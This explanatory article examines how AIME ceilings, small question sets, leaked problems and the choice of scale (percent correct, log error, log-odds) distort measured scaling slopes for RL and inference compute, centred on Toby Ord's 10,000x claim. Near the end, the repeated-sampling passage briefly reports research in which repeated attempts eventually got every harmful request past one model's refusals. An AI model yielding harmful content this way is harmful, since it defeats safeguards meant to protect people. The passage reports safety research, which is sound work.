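# How benchmark ceilings and accuracy metrics distort the scaling slopes of reasoning models

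## The claim that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of words of them, before it answers. Developers can try to raise its test scores by using more computation in training or by letting it write more steps per answer. To compare the two, researchers plot test scores against computation and measure how steeply the scores rise, which is called the scaling slope. Forecasts of how quickly AI will improve, and how much it will cost to run, rely on this slope. Scores on most tests can't exceed 100%, so plots for those tests have to flatten somewhere, and the measured slope depends partly on which stretch of the plot the data cover.

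In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the two slopes. He concluded that reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, needs twice as many tenfold increases in computation as longer answers do to produce the same gain. A slightly fuller preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, followed, which Oxford's repository lists as not peer reviewed.

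### Two ways to spend compute

"Compute" means an amount of computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. A reasoning model is trained in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across a huge volume of human text. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* describes the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), as one in which the model attempts difficult problems and receives feedback on its solutions. The training process rewards correct answers and adjusts the model so that the kind of reasoning that led to them becomes more likely. RL training compute is the computation used in this second stage alone.

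RL compute varies widely between models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. For Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-reasoning, the estimate is below 0.01% of pre-training compute. OpenAI, whose models supply the data for Ord's comparison, has not published an absolute figure for its RL compute.

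Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a longer chain of reasoning means more tokens, so researchers usually measure inference compute by counting output tokens.

The comparison matters because RL and inference affect a developer's budget differently. Ord pointed out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, an essay from earlier the same month, that a developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time a user asks a question. RL also started out so small beside pre-training that a developer could multiply it by 10 or 100 before doubling total training compute. Multiplying inference by 10 makes each answer ten times as expensive for as long as people use the model at that setting. A developer would therefore much rather get its gains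 from RL, but it was unclear how large those gains could be.

### The test and the axis

Ord's evidence comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs for strong high-school students. According to the MAA's *2024 American Invitational Mathematics Exam (AIME) I & II*, students have three hours to answer 15 questions, and each answer is an integer from 000 to 999. Guessing rarely works, and a computer can mark the answers. AI developers adopted the exam because older mathematics tests had become too easy. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports that the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

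The same post contains the chart on which Ord's argument rests. Like nearly all charts of this kind, it has a logarithmic horizontal axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. Researchers call a tenfold increase an order of magnitude, or OOM, so 100x is two OOMs and 10,000x is four. The logarithmic axis is practical because, when compute runs from 1x to 10,000x, an ordinary axis would squeeze everything up to 1,000x into the leftmost tenth of the chart.

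Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, points out that a straight line on this kind of chart can look like steady progress when the compute needed for each equal step is growing exponentially. Suppose a score rises by 30 percentage points per OOM, starting at 20% with one unit of compute. It reaches 50% at 10 units and 80% at 100, so the first 30 points take 9 extra units and the next 30 take 90.

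On a plot of score against the logarithm of compute, a line's slope is the gain in score per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute. A line half as steep as another needs twice as many OOMs for the same gain, which means squaring the compute multiplier. A gain that takes 3x the compute on the steeper line takes about 10x on the shallower one, and a gain that takes 100x on the steeper line takes 10,000x on the shallower one.

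Slope is also separate from how well a model performs with a given amount of compute. An improved model may reach every score with a third of the compute its predecessor needed, which shifts the whole line left without changing its slope. Forethought describes roughly this kind of shift from o1-preview to o1 on a visual puzzle test.

### Ord's argument

Both panels of OpenAI's chart show o1's accuracy on AIME, with a single attempt per problem, on the same vertical axis. The left panel plots accuracy against training compute, and the right panel plots it against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes. Ord judged that each covers almost exactly two OOMs, and the preprint reproduces a later, labelled version of the chart that confirms his estimate.

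In the right panel, 100x more inference compute raises o1's score from roughly 20% to roughly 80%, a slope of 30 points per OOM, which Ord regards as fairly typical. He finds nearly the same slope for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another AIME-style test, and a similar one for several families of OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. He allows that some models' scores level off below 80% on some tests, or climb at a different rate, often a worse one.

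In the left panel, 100x more RL training compute takes o1 only from about 33% to about 66%. Ord reads the slope as almost exactly half that of the inference panel. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% would take four OOMs instead of two, and this is where the headline figure comes from: RL needs a 10,000x increase to match what 100x does for inference. (The rounded readings, taken literally, give about 3.6 OOMs, or some 4,300x.)

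The 10,000x figure relies on extrapolation, because the RL panel covers neither 20% nor 80%. Ord extends the line 13 points below the lowest reading and 14 points above the highest, which assumes that it stays straight over nearly twice the range that OpenAI plotted.

Ord knew that two panels are thin evidence, so he looked for a check. When OpenAI launched o3, the successor to o1, it showed a graph of both models' scores on a different version of the AIME over the course of training. The o1 points span three OOMs and the o3 points a fourth. Over the four OOMs the score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per OOM, which is very close to the 15 that Ord's rule requires. The graph also covers most of the range he previously had to extrapolate across, since it runs past 80% and misses only the stretch from 20% to about 26%.

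This check has weaknesses too. OpenAI's presenters didn't explain the graph beyond what was on the screen, so reading its horizontal axis as RL training compute is an inference, though a good one. Epoch AI argues for this reading because the earliest o1 point, with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, already scores around 25%, which would be very unlikely if the axis also counted pre-training. A bigger problem for Ord is that OpenAI (2025) reported in its launch post an additional order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" for o3. If the o3 points come from a model that also wrote longer answers than o1 did, part of the last rise in score comes from inference, and the true RL slope would be lower than 15.5. The graph doesn't show answer length, so it can't settle this.

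Ord also cites comparisons of token use across o1, o3 and GPT-5 that fit the same rule, in which 10x the RL compute has about the same effect as 3x the tokens. All of this evidence comes from one company's models, and he knew of no published RL training curves from OpenAI on any other test. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI advised treating the 10,000x figure with caution for much the same reasons.

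Ord concludes that RL gains have been cheap only because RL compute started so far below pre-training compute. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by close to 10. He therefore expected one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 (the preprint allows for a hundredfold increase). After that, further gains from this method would have to come mostly from longer and more expensive answers.

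### Why the range of scores matters

Both versions of the essay note that the points in the o1 panels lie on a fairly straight line, "presumably the central part of a larger S-curve". AIME scores are bounded between 0% and 100%. A line rising 30 points per OOM would climb from 0% to 100% in little more than three OOMs, so it has to bend before reaching the top. At the bottom, a model that solves almost no problems can gain a good deal of compute without its score moving much. Over a wide enough range of compute, the line therefore becomes an S, flat at both ends and steepest around the middle.

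This shape appears in results from the 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, which Forethought reproduces. *Large Language Monkeys* ran language models on the same problems up to thousands of times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The curves looked straight on a logarithmic axis between success rates of about 20% and 80%, but were S-curves over a wider range of compute.

An invented example shows how much this can change a slope. Suppose one model's score on one test follows a single symmetrical S-curve as one kind of compute increases, rising from 20% to 80% over two OOMs, as o1's score did in the inference panel.

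| Compute, relative to the start | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 20% | |
| 10x | 50% | 30 points |
| 100x | 80% | 30 points |
| 1,000x | 94% | 14 points |
| 10,000x | 98.5% | about 4 points |

A researcher with data from 1x to 100x compute measures a slope of 30 points per order of magnitude (OOM). A colleague with data from 100x to 10,000x measures a little over 9. At the colleague's slope, a 60-point gain would take about 6.5 OOMs, or some 3 million times more compute, although the first researcher saw the same gain with 100x. The two measurements differ only in the range of compute they cover. If someone labelled the first range "inference" and the second "RL", the slopes would appear to show that RL needs more than three times as many OOMs for the same gain.

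OpenAI's own figures for o1 show some of this effect. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Sixty-four attempts use about 1.8 OOMs more inference than one, so the consensus method gained about 5 points per OOM, compared with 30 in the middle of the chart. Some of the drop must come from the method, since voting among separate attempts uses compute differently from reasoning for longer. But a model that starts at 74% can gain at most 26 points with any method.

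Ord kept straight trend lines in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, although he had noted a problem with them two weeks earlier in his essay on inference-scaling. In that essay he divided a model's gain on a mock AIME between RL and longer answers, and wrote that a straight trend line could not hold so close to the lower bound. He redrew the trend with several S-shaped curves and found that RL still accounted for the smaller share under all of them.

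His conclusion is not necessarily an artefact. In the o1 chart, the RL window of 33% to 66% sits inside the inference window of 20% to 80%, in what should be the steepest part of an S-curve. Unless the RL curve levels off well short of 100%, flattening at the ends of the curve lowers the inference slope slightly more than the RL slope, so it cannot explain why RL came out lower. The o3 graph is more vulnerable to this effect. Its points go up to 88%, where an S-curve has started to flatten, so the average of 15.5 points per OOM combines the steep part with the start of the flat part. A disappointing gain from the last tenfold increase on that graph could mean that RL was becoming less effective, or only that o3 had few questions left to get right.

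## What an AIME score can resolve near the top

Before reading a slope off a chart like the o3 graph, a researcher needs to know whether the test could still measure a gain. On the AIME, that depends on the number of questions, how much luck affects a score, and whether a perfect score was possible under the test conditions.

### Thirty questions, 3.3 points each

The MAA sets two AIME papers a year, AIME I and AIME II, which it says have different questions of equal difficulty. A student may take only one, but a model can be tested on both, so AI researchers usually pool them. The UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026*, a ready-made version of the exam for testing models, has 30 problems, 15 from each paper. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the four highest possible scores on a single run are 90%, 93.3%, 96.7% and 100%. A published score of 95% must be an average over several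 runs or come from a larger pool of questions.

Guessing adds almost nothing to an AIME score. A model that guessed on all 30 questions would average 0.03 correct answers, or 0.1%, compared with 20% on a multiple-choice test with five options. Low AIME scores therefore reflect problems that the model solved or had seen before.

The questions generally get harder through each paper. Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, a wiki page from a company that sponsors the contest, rates their difficulty from 3 to 6, with the first five at 3. The median student gets between 4 and 6 of the 15 right, according to *AIME*, a leaderboard from Vals AI, which tests language models. A strong model already solves the easy questions, so its last gains come from the few hard ones. If only the last two problems on each of the two papers are still hard for a model, its score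 can vary by only four questions out of 30, or about 13 percentage points.

### How much luck goes into one score

A model's score on 30 AIME questions would have been somewhat different with another year's questions, or on a second run, because models generate text partly at random. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the average the model would reach over an endless supply of similar questions. For a fraction correct p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 30 questions, that is about 9 percentage points at a score of 50% and 5.5 at 90%.

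AIME scores look more precise near 100% because they have less room to vary, but their uncertainty in log-odds grows there. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for accuracy p, stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the standard error in log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n questions.

| Correct out of 30 | Score | Standard error, points | Log-odds | Standard error, log-odds |
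|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 9.1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 24 | 80% | 7.3 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| 27 | 90% | 5.5 | 2.20 | 0.61 |
| 29 | 96.7% | 3.3 | 3.37 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 100% | 0 | infinite | undefined |

The formula wrongly assigns zero uncertainty to a perfect score, because a model with a true success rate of 95% would get all 30 questions right about one time in five, and a model at 90.5% would do so about one time in twenty. A perfect score also has infinite log-odds, so it must be adjusted before anyone can plot it on that scale or fit a line through it. A score of 29 out of 30 isn't much more informative, because it is compatible with a long-run error rate between about 0.1% and 17%.

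### What repeated runs remove

Developers reduce the noise by running a model several times on the same questions and averaging the results. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on new mathematics competitions, ran each model four times per question (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). Vals AI runs each model eight times. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, also reports an average of eight answers per question.

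Extra runs reduce the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from which questions the MAA happened to set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on the statistics of model testing, works through a case in which the questions are spread evenly from ones the model never solves to ones it always solves. Two runs cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. For a 30-question test, the standard error is 9.1 points with one run, 6.5 with four, and 5.9 with eight, and getting it below 5.3 would take more questions.

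Researchers disagree about how to state the remaining uncertainty. Balunovic and colleagues treated four runs on 30 questions as 120 independent answers, which puts a 95% confidence interval of ±3.9 points around GPT-5's score of 95% on AIME 2025. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* rejects this pooling because four answers to one question are not independent. A later MathArena paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), tested the method by simulating 1,000 evaluations per model and test, using an estimated chance of success on each question. The 95% intervals contained the true average about 96% of the time.

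Because the simulation kept the questions fixed, the pooled interval works for predicting a model's score on a rerun of the same 30 questions but is too narrow for predicting its score on next year's exam. Even this interval is too wide to separate most strong models. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 91.7% on AIME 2025, and its rank among 51 models could have been anywhere from 1st to 15th.

A slope includes the noise in the scores at both ends. Suppose each endpoint in the two o1 panels that Ord compared came from a single run on 30 questions. The rise from 33% to 66% with RL would have a standard error of about 12 points, and the rise from 20% to 80% with inference about 10. The two rises differ by 27 points, with a standard error of 16, so the difference would be less than the two standard errors that researchers usually require.

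The actual uncertainty is probably smaller than that. Each panel has more than two points, OpenAI may have averaged many runs, and an unusually hard set of questions lowers both ends of a line together. Still, 30 questions are too few to establish that one slope is almost exactly half of another.

### What holds a ceiling below 100%

A ceiling is the highest score that a test and its settings allow. One wrong entry in the answer key of a 30-question test lowers the ceiling to 96.7%, even for a model that solves everything. Flaws like this can be common among hard problems, because selecting problems that every model fails also selects the broken ones. The MathArena team built Apex from competition problems that leading models of August 2025 had all failed. At a late stage 24 problems remained, and closer checking showed that half of them had some fault that kept the best models from solving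 them.

The AIME seems to have few broken questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the top score on Vals AI's leaderboard, 98.13% over eight runs on the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025. That is 471 correct answers out of 480, or nine misses. The model would miss a question with a wrong answer key in all eight runs, so at most one of the 60 can be broken or consistently too hard for it.

Limits on answer length matter more for slopes, because they cap the inference compute that the slope is measured against. A.X K2's developers let the model write until it fills its context window, the most text it can handle at once, and mark every answer that hits the limit as wrong. With a tight limit, a model on a high-effort setting loses the long answers that the extra compute was meant to allow. Its curve then flattens, and a reader could easily conclude that more inference had stopped helping.

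*Beyond Benchmarks* lists several such problems that the MathArena team ran into:

- Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was nearly perfect on AIME 2026 but did poorly on a harder set, where it often ran into a limit of 128,000 tokens. Its score improved significantly once the team switched on a setting that the software marked as obsolete.
- A server in front of the Chinese GLM models cut off requests that stayed idle for several minutes, which hit the hardest questions most.
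- The phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made Google's Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early.
- Early hosting services for GPT-OSS, a family of open OpenAI models with low, medium and high reasoning effort, ignored the setting and always ran medium. Anyone who plotted score against effort on such a service would have found a slope of zero.

Some questions may also be beyond a model at every setting. GPT-5 got 100% of the algebra problems right across the four 2025 competitions that Balunovic and colleagues pooled, but only 81% of the geometry problems. If a few problems of one kind stay out of reach, the curve levels off below 100% and looks the same as it would with a wrong answer key. A fitted curve therefore needs to allow a plateau below 100%.

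A score of 97% over four runs means about four misses in 120 answers. If all four are on the same question, the model has probably hit a ceiling. If they are on four different questions, the model can solve every question but sometimes slips, and more compute may still help. Only the results for each question can distinguish these cases.

### Leaked questions

AIME problems and their answers are easy to find online, so if a model was trained after an exam, its training data may include them. A developer can also leak information about a test into a model without training on it, by using test scores to choose between versions. Researchers call both contamination.

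Balunovic and colleagues checked for leaked problems by comparing models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Because one exam might have been harder, they used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty, assuming that a model should match roughly the same percentile of students in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this predicted, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher. The same comparison showed a much smaller gap on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data. The most likely explanation is therefore that the AIME 2024 problems leaked into training data.

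Even a new exam can be partly contaminated. Using an AI research tool, the MathArena team found that 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 resembled problems already posted on sites such as Quora and Mathematics Stack Exchange. These 8 were mostly easier problems, and the team judged that they didn't affect the overall results.

The o1 scores show no obvious sign of a large leak. MathArena measured 82% on AIME 2025, which took place after OpenAI introduced the model, while OpenAI reported 74% on the 2024 exams. This is weak evidence, since the settings may differ and the 2025 exams may have been easier. Vals AI measured only 71% for o1 on both years combined.

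Leaked questions can make a measured slope too high or too low. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the questions and answers them correctly however long it reasons. A true rise from 20% to 80% is then measured as a rise from 36% to 84%, which is 48 points instead of 60, so the inference slope is a fifth too low. If the leaked problems are in the RL training material, more RL gives the model more chances to memorise them, and the measured RL slope is too high. Comparing the two kinds of compute on a leaked test could therefore make RL look better than it is.

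### Where AIME scores stand in 2026

On AIME 2025, GPT-4o scored 12%, o1 82% and GPT-5 95%, while the top 1% of human contestants averaged 84%. Balunovic and colleagues warned in 2025 that such tests might saturate as early as 2026, and they did. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from May 2026, reports 97% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on AIME 2026 and concludes that the exam no longer separates the leading models. It is now useful only for testing smaller models and comparing training methods.

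Vals AI stopped running the AIME on new models for the same reason. In its final table, dated 16 April 2026, the top 12 models are within 2.7 points of each other, which is less than two questions out of 60.

Developers' own figures reach slightly higher than MathArena's 97%. The score aggregator LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* page lists 35 models between 29.3% and 99.2%. One wrong answer in 120 would give the top score, but the page doesn't record who ran that test or with what software, so it is hard to compare with MathArena's. The *A.X K2 Technical Report*, from August 2026, still includes AIME 2026, alongside Apex and other harder problems.

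A test can also stop separating models when their scores are well below 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation by comparing the spread of the top models' scores with the uncertainty in those scores, regardless of how close they are to 100%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) expresses this as an index, exp(−R²), where R is the range of the top five scores relative to the uncertainty. It labels saturation "very high" when the index is at least 0.9, which means the range is less than about a third of the uncertainty. By this definition, a test on which every leading model scores 60% is as saturated as one on which they all score 97%.

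The last few points on the AIME can still reflect reliability. Epoch AI sorted competition problems by difficulty and found that public models solved over 95% of those rated up to 5, while GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 and 7. Epoch AI attributed the remaining gap to reliability. Answer length can also distinguish models with the same score. Four models on the Vals AI leaderboard are tied at 95.63%, but they used between about 15,600 and 28,700 tokens per test.

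### Signs that a range is too close to a limit

The limit can be 100%, 0% or a ceiling somewhere below 100%. Any of the following is a reason to distrust a slope, or to drop the points concerned:

- One end of the range is within two standard errors of 0% or 100%. For a single run on 30 questions, that means 3 or fewer correct answers, or 27 or more. Both of the o1 windows pass this check, but o3's last point, at 88%, is right on the edge.
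- The earlier slope predicts a bigger gain than the test has left.
- Neighbouring points differ by less than one question, or change order when someone repeats the runs.
- The model misses the same questions at every compute setting, which suggests a wrong answer key or problems that are out of its reach.
- The share of answers that hit a token or time limit rises with compute.
- Scores on an older paper are well above scores on a paper that came out after the model did, by more than human results for the two years would explain.

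## Percent correct, error rate and log-odds as scales for a slope

After dropping scores that lie too close to a limit, a researcher can plot the rest as percent correct, error rate on a logarithmic axis, or log-odds. These scales give different slopes from the same data, and switching between them can change which of two slopes is steeper. The choice of scale determines which gains count as equal, for example whether a rise from 50% to 55% is as much progress as a rise from 90% to 95%. In the formulas below, p is the fraction correct, C is the amount of compute and x is the base-10 logarithm of C, so an increase of 1 in x is one order of magnitude (OOM) of compute.

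### What a constant slope means on each scale

On the percent scale, a constant slope means p = a + bx, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. At 30 points per tenfold increase, a model gains nine questions on a 30-question AIME each time, whether it starts with three right or eighteen. The formula breaks down when the line reaches 0% or 100%. Points are easy to interpret, though, and they average directly across questions, so if the chance of success on every question rises by 3 points, the score does too.

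The error rate is 1 − p. A constant slope on its logarithm means that each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. This is a power law, 1 − p = B·C^(−k). If k is 0.3, each tenfold increase halves the errors, and a model at 80% goes to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. On the percent-correct scale, the slope is dp/dx = k·ln(10)·(1 − p), where x = log₁₀ C, so it is proportional to the error rate. The curve is therefore steepest at the lowest scores and can't describe the slow start of a model that still fails almost everything. At low enough compute, it also gives scores below 0%.

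If the slope is constant in log-odds, then ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + βx, and each OOM multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same number. The invented model whose score went from 20% to 50%, 80%, 94% and 98.5% had odds of 1/4, 1, 4, 16 and 64, so its β is ln 4, or 1.39 per OOM, throughout. Solving for p gives the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−(α + βx))).

The slope of that curve in points follows in two steps. Let z = ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the log-odds. Then dz/dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)). Since z rises by β for each unit of x, the chain rule gives

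dp/dx = βp(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.029 at 97%. With a constant β, the slope in points at 90% is therefore 36% of the slope at 50%, and at 97% it is about 12%. The same calculation for the other scales shows how differently they treat the top of a test:

| Score | Slope in points, if constant in percent correct | If constant in log-odds | If constant in log error rate |
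|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 64% | 160% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 64% | 40% |
| 90% | 100% | 36% | 20% |
| 97% | 100% | 12% | 6% |

(Each entry is a percentage of the slope at a score of 50%.)

When accuracy p is close to 1, log-odds rise about as fast as the log error rate falls, because p/(1 − p) is close to 1/(1 − p). The probit scale replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which has a very similar S shape but thinner tails.

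Between 20% and 80% correct, the choice of scale hardly matters. A logistic curve stays within 1.7 points of a straight line there, a gap of about half a question on a 30-question test, which is too small to detect in a single AIME result. But comparing slopes from different parts of the range can still mislead. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, o1's trend may have been slightly steeper than o1-preview's, but Forethought points out that slopes should get steeper anyway as scores approach 50%.

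### The same two gains on four scales

Suppose one kind of compute raises a score from 33% to 66%, another kind raises it from 80% to 95%, and each gain takes 100x more compute. Which kind has the steeper slope depends on the scale:

| Scale | 33% to 66% | 80% to 95% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 33 points | 15 points | 33% to 66%, by 2.2 times |
| Probit | 0.85 | 0.80 | 33% to 66%, by 6% |
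| Log-odds | 1.37 | 1.56 | 80% to 95%, by 14% |
| Log error rate (natural log) | 0.68 | 1.39 | 80% to 95%, by 2 times |

On a 30-question test, a rise from 33% to 66% adds about ten correct answers and halves the errors, while a rise from 80% to 95% adds four or five correct answers and leaves only a quarter of the errors. Someone who wants to know how many more problems a model can solve would care about the added answers, but someone who has to check every answer for mistakes would care more about the errors.

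Probit and log-odds give different results here even though their curves look almost the same. Neither result would be distinguishable from noise in a real test. A log-odds gap of 0.19 would reach two standard errors only if each of the four scores came from about 4,000 independent questions, and the MAA sets 30 a year.

Psychologists faced this problem in memory experiments where one group appeared to gain more than another. In *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978), Geoffrey Loftus pointed out that the percentage of items a person recalls need not be proportional to the strength of the memory, so changing the scale can remove some of these differences in gain. It can't remove a difference when the lines for the two groups cross.

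A similar rule works for scaling slopes, because any sensible scale increases with p. If the range of one gain contains the range of the other, the wider gain is larger on every such scale. This is the case for o1, so no change of scale can make its RL gain larger than its inference gain, although the ratio between them can change. If the ranges overlap only in part or not at all, some increasing scales make the first gain larger and others make the second larger. The choice of scale then needs a justification, and the best one would be evidence that scores follow a straight line on that scale.

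### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The most direct support for using the log error rate for RL comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used RL to train 63 language models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems.

The researchers report a power law between compute and "test loss". In most scaling research, loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Here it means the error rate, the fraction of problems the model fails to solve, and the main results use 500 problems held out of training. The power law is a straight line when log error is plotted against log compute. It fits with an R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and the same form fits models from Meta's Llama 3 family.

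In Tan and colleagues' model, the exponent k grows with the number of parameters N and levels off at Kmax, following k(N) = Kmax/(1 + N₀/N). One of their fits, for models without instruction training, has Kmax = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion, which gives the 72-billion-parameter model an exponent of about 0.114. For that model, ten times the RL compute removes about 23% of the errors, and halving them takes roughly 430 times the compute. Kmax is small in all the compute fits, ranging from 0.07 to 0.15, and is lower for Llama 3 than for Qwen2.5.

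This is good evidence for a power law only over the range tested, where the error rate fell from about 0.95 to about 0.4. Those error rates correspond to scores of 5% to 60%, well below the part of the scale where the three axes differ most. A curve with an exponent of 0.114 that ends at the 72-billion-parameter model's reported error rate of 0.436 would start, two orders of magnitude earlier, at a score of 26%. Halfway along, the power law predicts a score of 43%, compared with 41% for a straight line in percent correct and 40% for a straight line in log-odds. Scores from repeated training runs of that model had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a high R² is little evidence of which scale is right.

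In an appendix, Tan and colleagues also fitted an alternative curve, because their results looked somewhat S-shaped even on logarithmic axes. The error rate on this curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of training data and falls towards a floor that depends on model size. When fitted to the first 30% of training, the curve closely predicted the rest. Its exponent is close to zero at both ends and largest near the middle, and extending the curve to scores of 90% requires knowing the floor.

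Two other features of the study limit its use for comparing RL with inference. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) warn that the fitted coefficients depend on the test, since performance improved at different rates on GSM8K (a set of grade-school problems) and the AIME. They also report that most of the larger models wrote longer answers as RL went on, and that longer answers were associated with higher accuracy. Some of the gain on the RL axis may therefore come from extra inference compute.

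### Evidence from repeated sampling

On the inference side, the closest thing to a power law comes from repeated sampling. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that with m attempts, coverage c (the share of problems that a model solves at least once) approximately followed

c = exp(−a·m^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the test. Taking logarithms gives −ln c = a·m^(−b), so the power law applies to the logarithm of the success rate. Near the top this is almost the same as the error rate: at a coverage of 95%, −ln c is 0.051 and the error rate is 0.05. At a coverage of 10% they are 2.3 and 0.9. Plotted in points against the logarithm of m, the formula gives a lopsided S-curve that is steepest at 37%, where a logistic curve would be steepest at 50%. The fit is also loose in places, most obviously on MiniF2F-MATH, a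 set of problems that models must prove in a formal language.

Coverage also differs from an AIME score because the AIME requires the model to commit to one answer. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of a small Llama 3 model from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority vote or a second model that scored the attempts chose the answer, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. For the same attempts, the exponent on the log error scale is about 0.52 for coverage and 0.003 for the chosen answers.

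The exponent of 0.52 is sensitive to the result on a single problem. Brown and colleagues used 128 MATH problems, so 98.44% coverage means the model left two unsolved. If it had solved one of those two, the exponent would have been 0.67. On another test, GSM8K, the only problem that a larger Llama 3 model never solved in 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the answer key.

Brown and colleagues fitted the power law without explaining it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, 2025) noticed that it shouldn't hold for any single problem. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance that m attempts all fail is (1 − q)^m, which falls exponentially. With q at 10%, the failure rate is 35% after 10 attempts and about 0.003% after 100. They confirmed the exponential fall on 128 mathematics problems and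 on 159 harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse, where success meant getting past the refusal.

The power law appears only in the average over problems. Most problems are solved quickly, but a few have tiny values of q and stay unsolved for thousands of attempts, so they come to dominate the remaining failures. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of problems near q = 0 is proportional to q^(b − 1), and that, under mild assumptions, this condition is also necessary. Every harmful request eventually got through to one Llama 3 model, so it had no such tail, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law.

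If the values of q on a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after m attempts is 1/(m + 1), so the score is 50% with one attempt, 91% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The odds of success are m/(m + 1) divided by 1/(m + 1), which is m. Plotted against log m, the log-odds form a straight line, and so does the log error once m is large. The same model would have a shallower line on a test with a larger share of nearly impossible questions. The slope therefore depends on the mix of questions at least as much as on how well the model uses its compute.

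### Averages over unequal questions

The mix of questions causes a further problem for log-odds, because the log-odds of an average score can be very different from the average of the log-odds on each question.

Suppose a model solves half of the questions on a test 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, for an average of 50%. Extra compute raises its log-odds by one unit on every question. The easy questions go from 99% to 99.6%, the hard ones from 1% to 2.7%, and the average from 50% to 51.2%. The log-odds of the average score rise by only 0.05. If every question had started at 50%, the same improvement would have raised the score to 73%. Using the log error rate instead doesn't help, since it changes by only 0.02 on the test with easy and hard questions.

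The size of the effect follows from the slope formula. If log-odds rise by β per OOM on every question, the average score P rises by β times the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance of success on question i. That average equals P(1 − P) − V, where V is the variance of the pᵢ across questions. Dividing by P(1 − P) turns the result back into log-odds:

measured slope = β·(1 − V/(P(1 − P))).

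If the questions' solve rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, V is 1/12 and P(1 − P) is 1/4, so the measured slope is two-thirds of the true one. For the test with half its questions at 99% and half at 1%, the measured slope is about 4% of the true one.

The fraction 1 − V/(P(1 − P)) is also the share of the variance in a score that repeated runs on the same questions can remove, which was two-thirds in the case from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A researcher with several runs per question can therefore estimate how far the average understates the slope, but not from a published average alone. When two kinds of compute are compared on the same exam, the understatement cancels only if both leave success rates equally spread out across the questions. This may not hold if, for example, RL makes a model reliable on problems it already solves about half the time, while longer answers let it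 solve problems it couldn't before.

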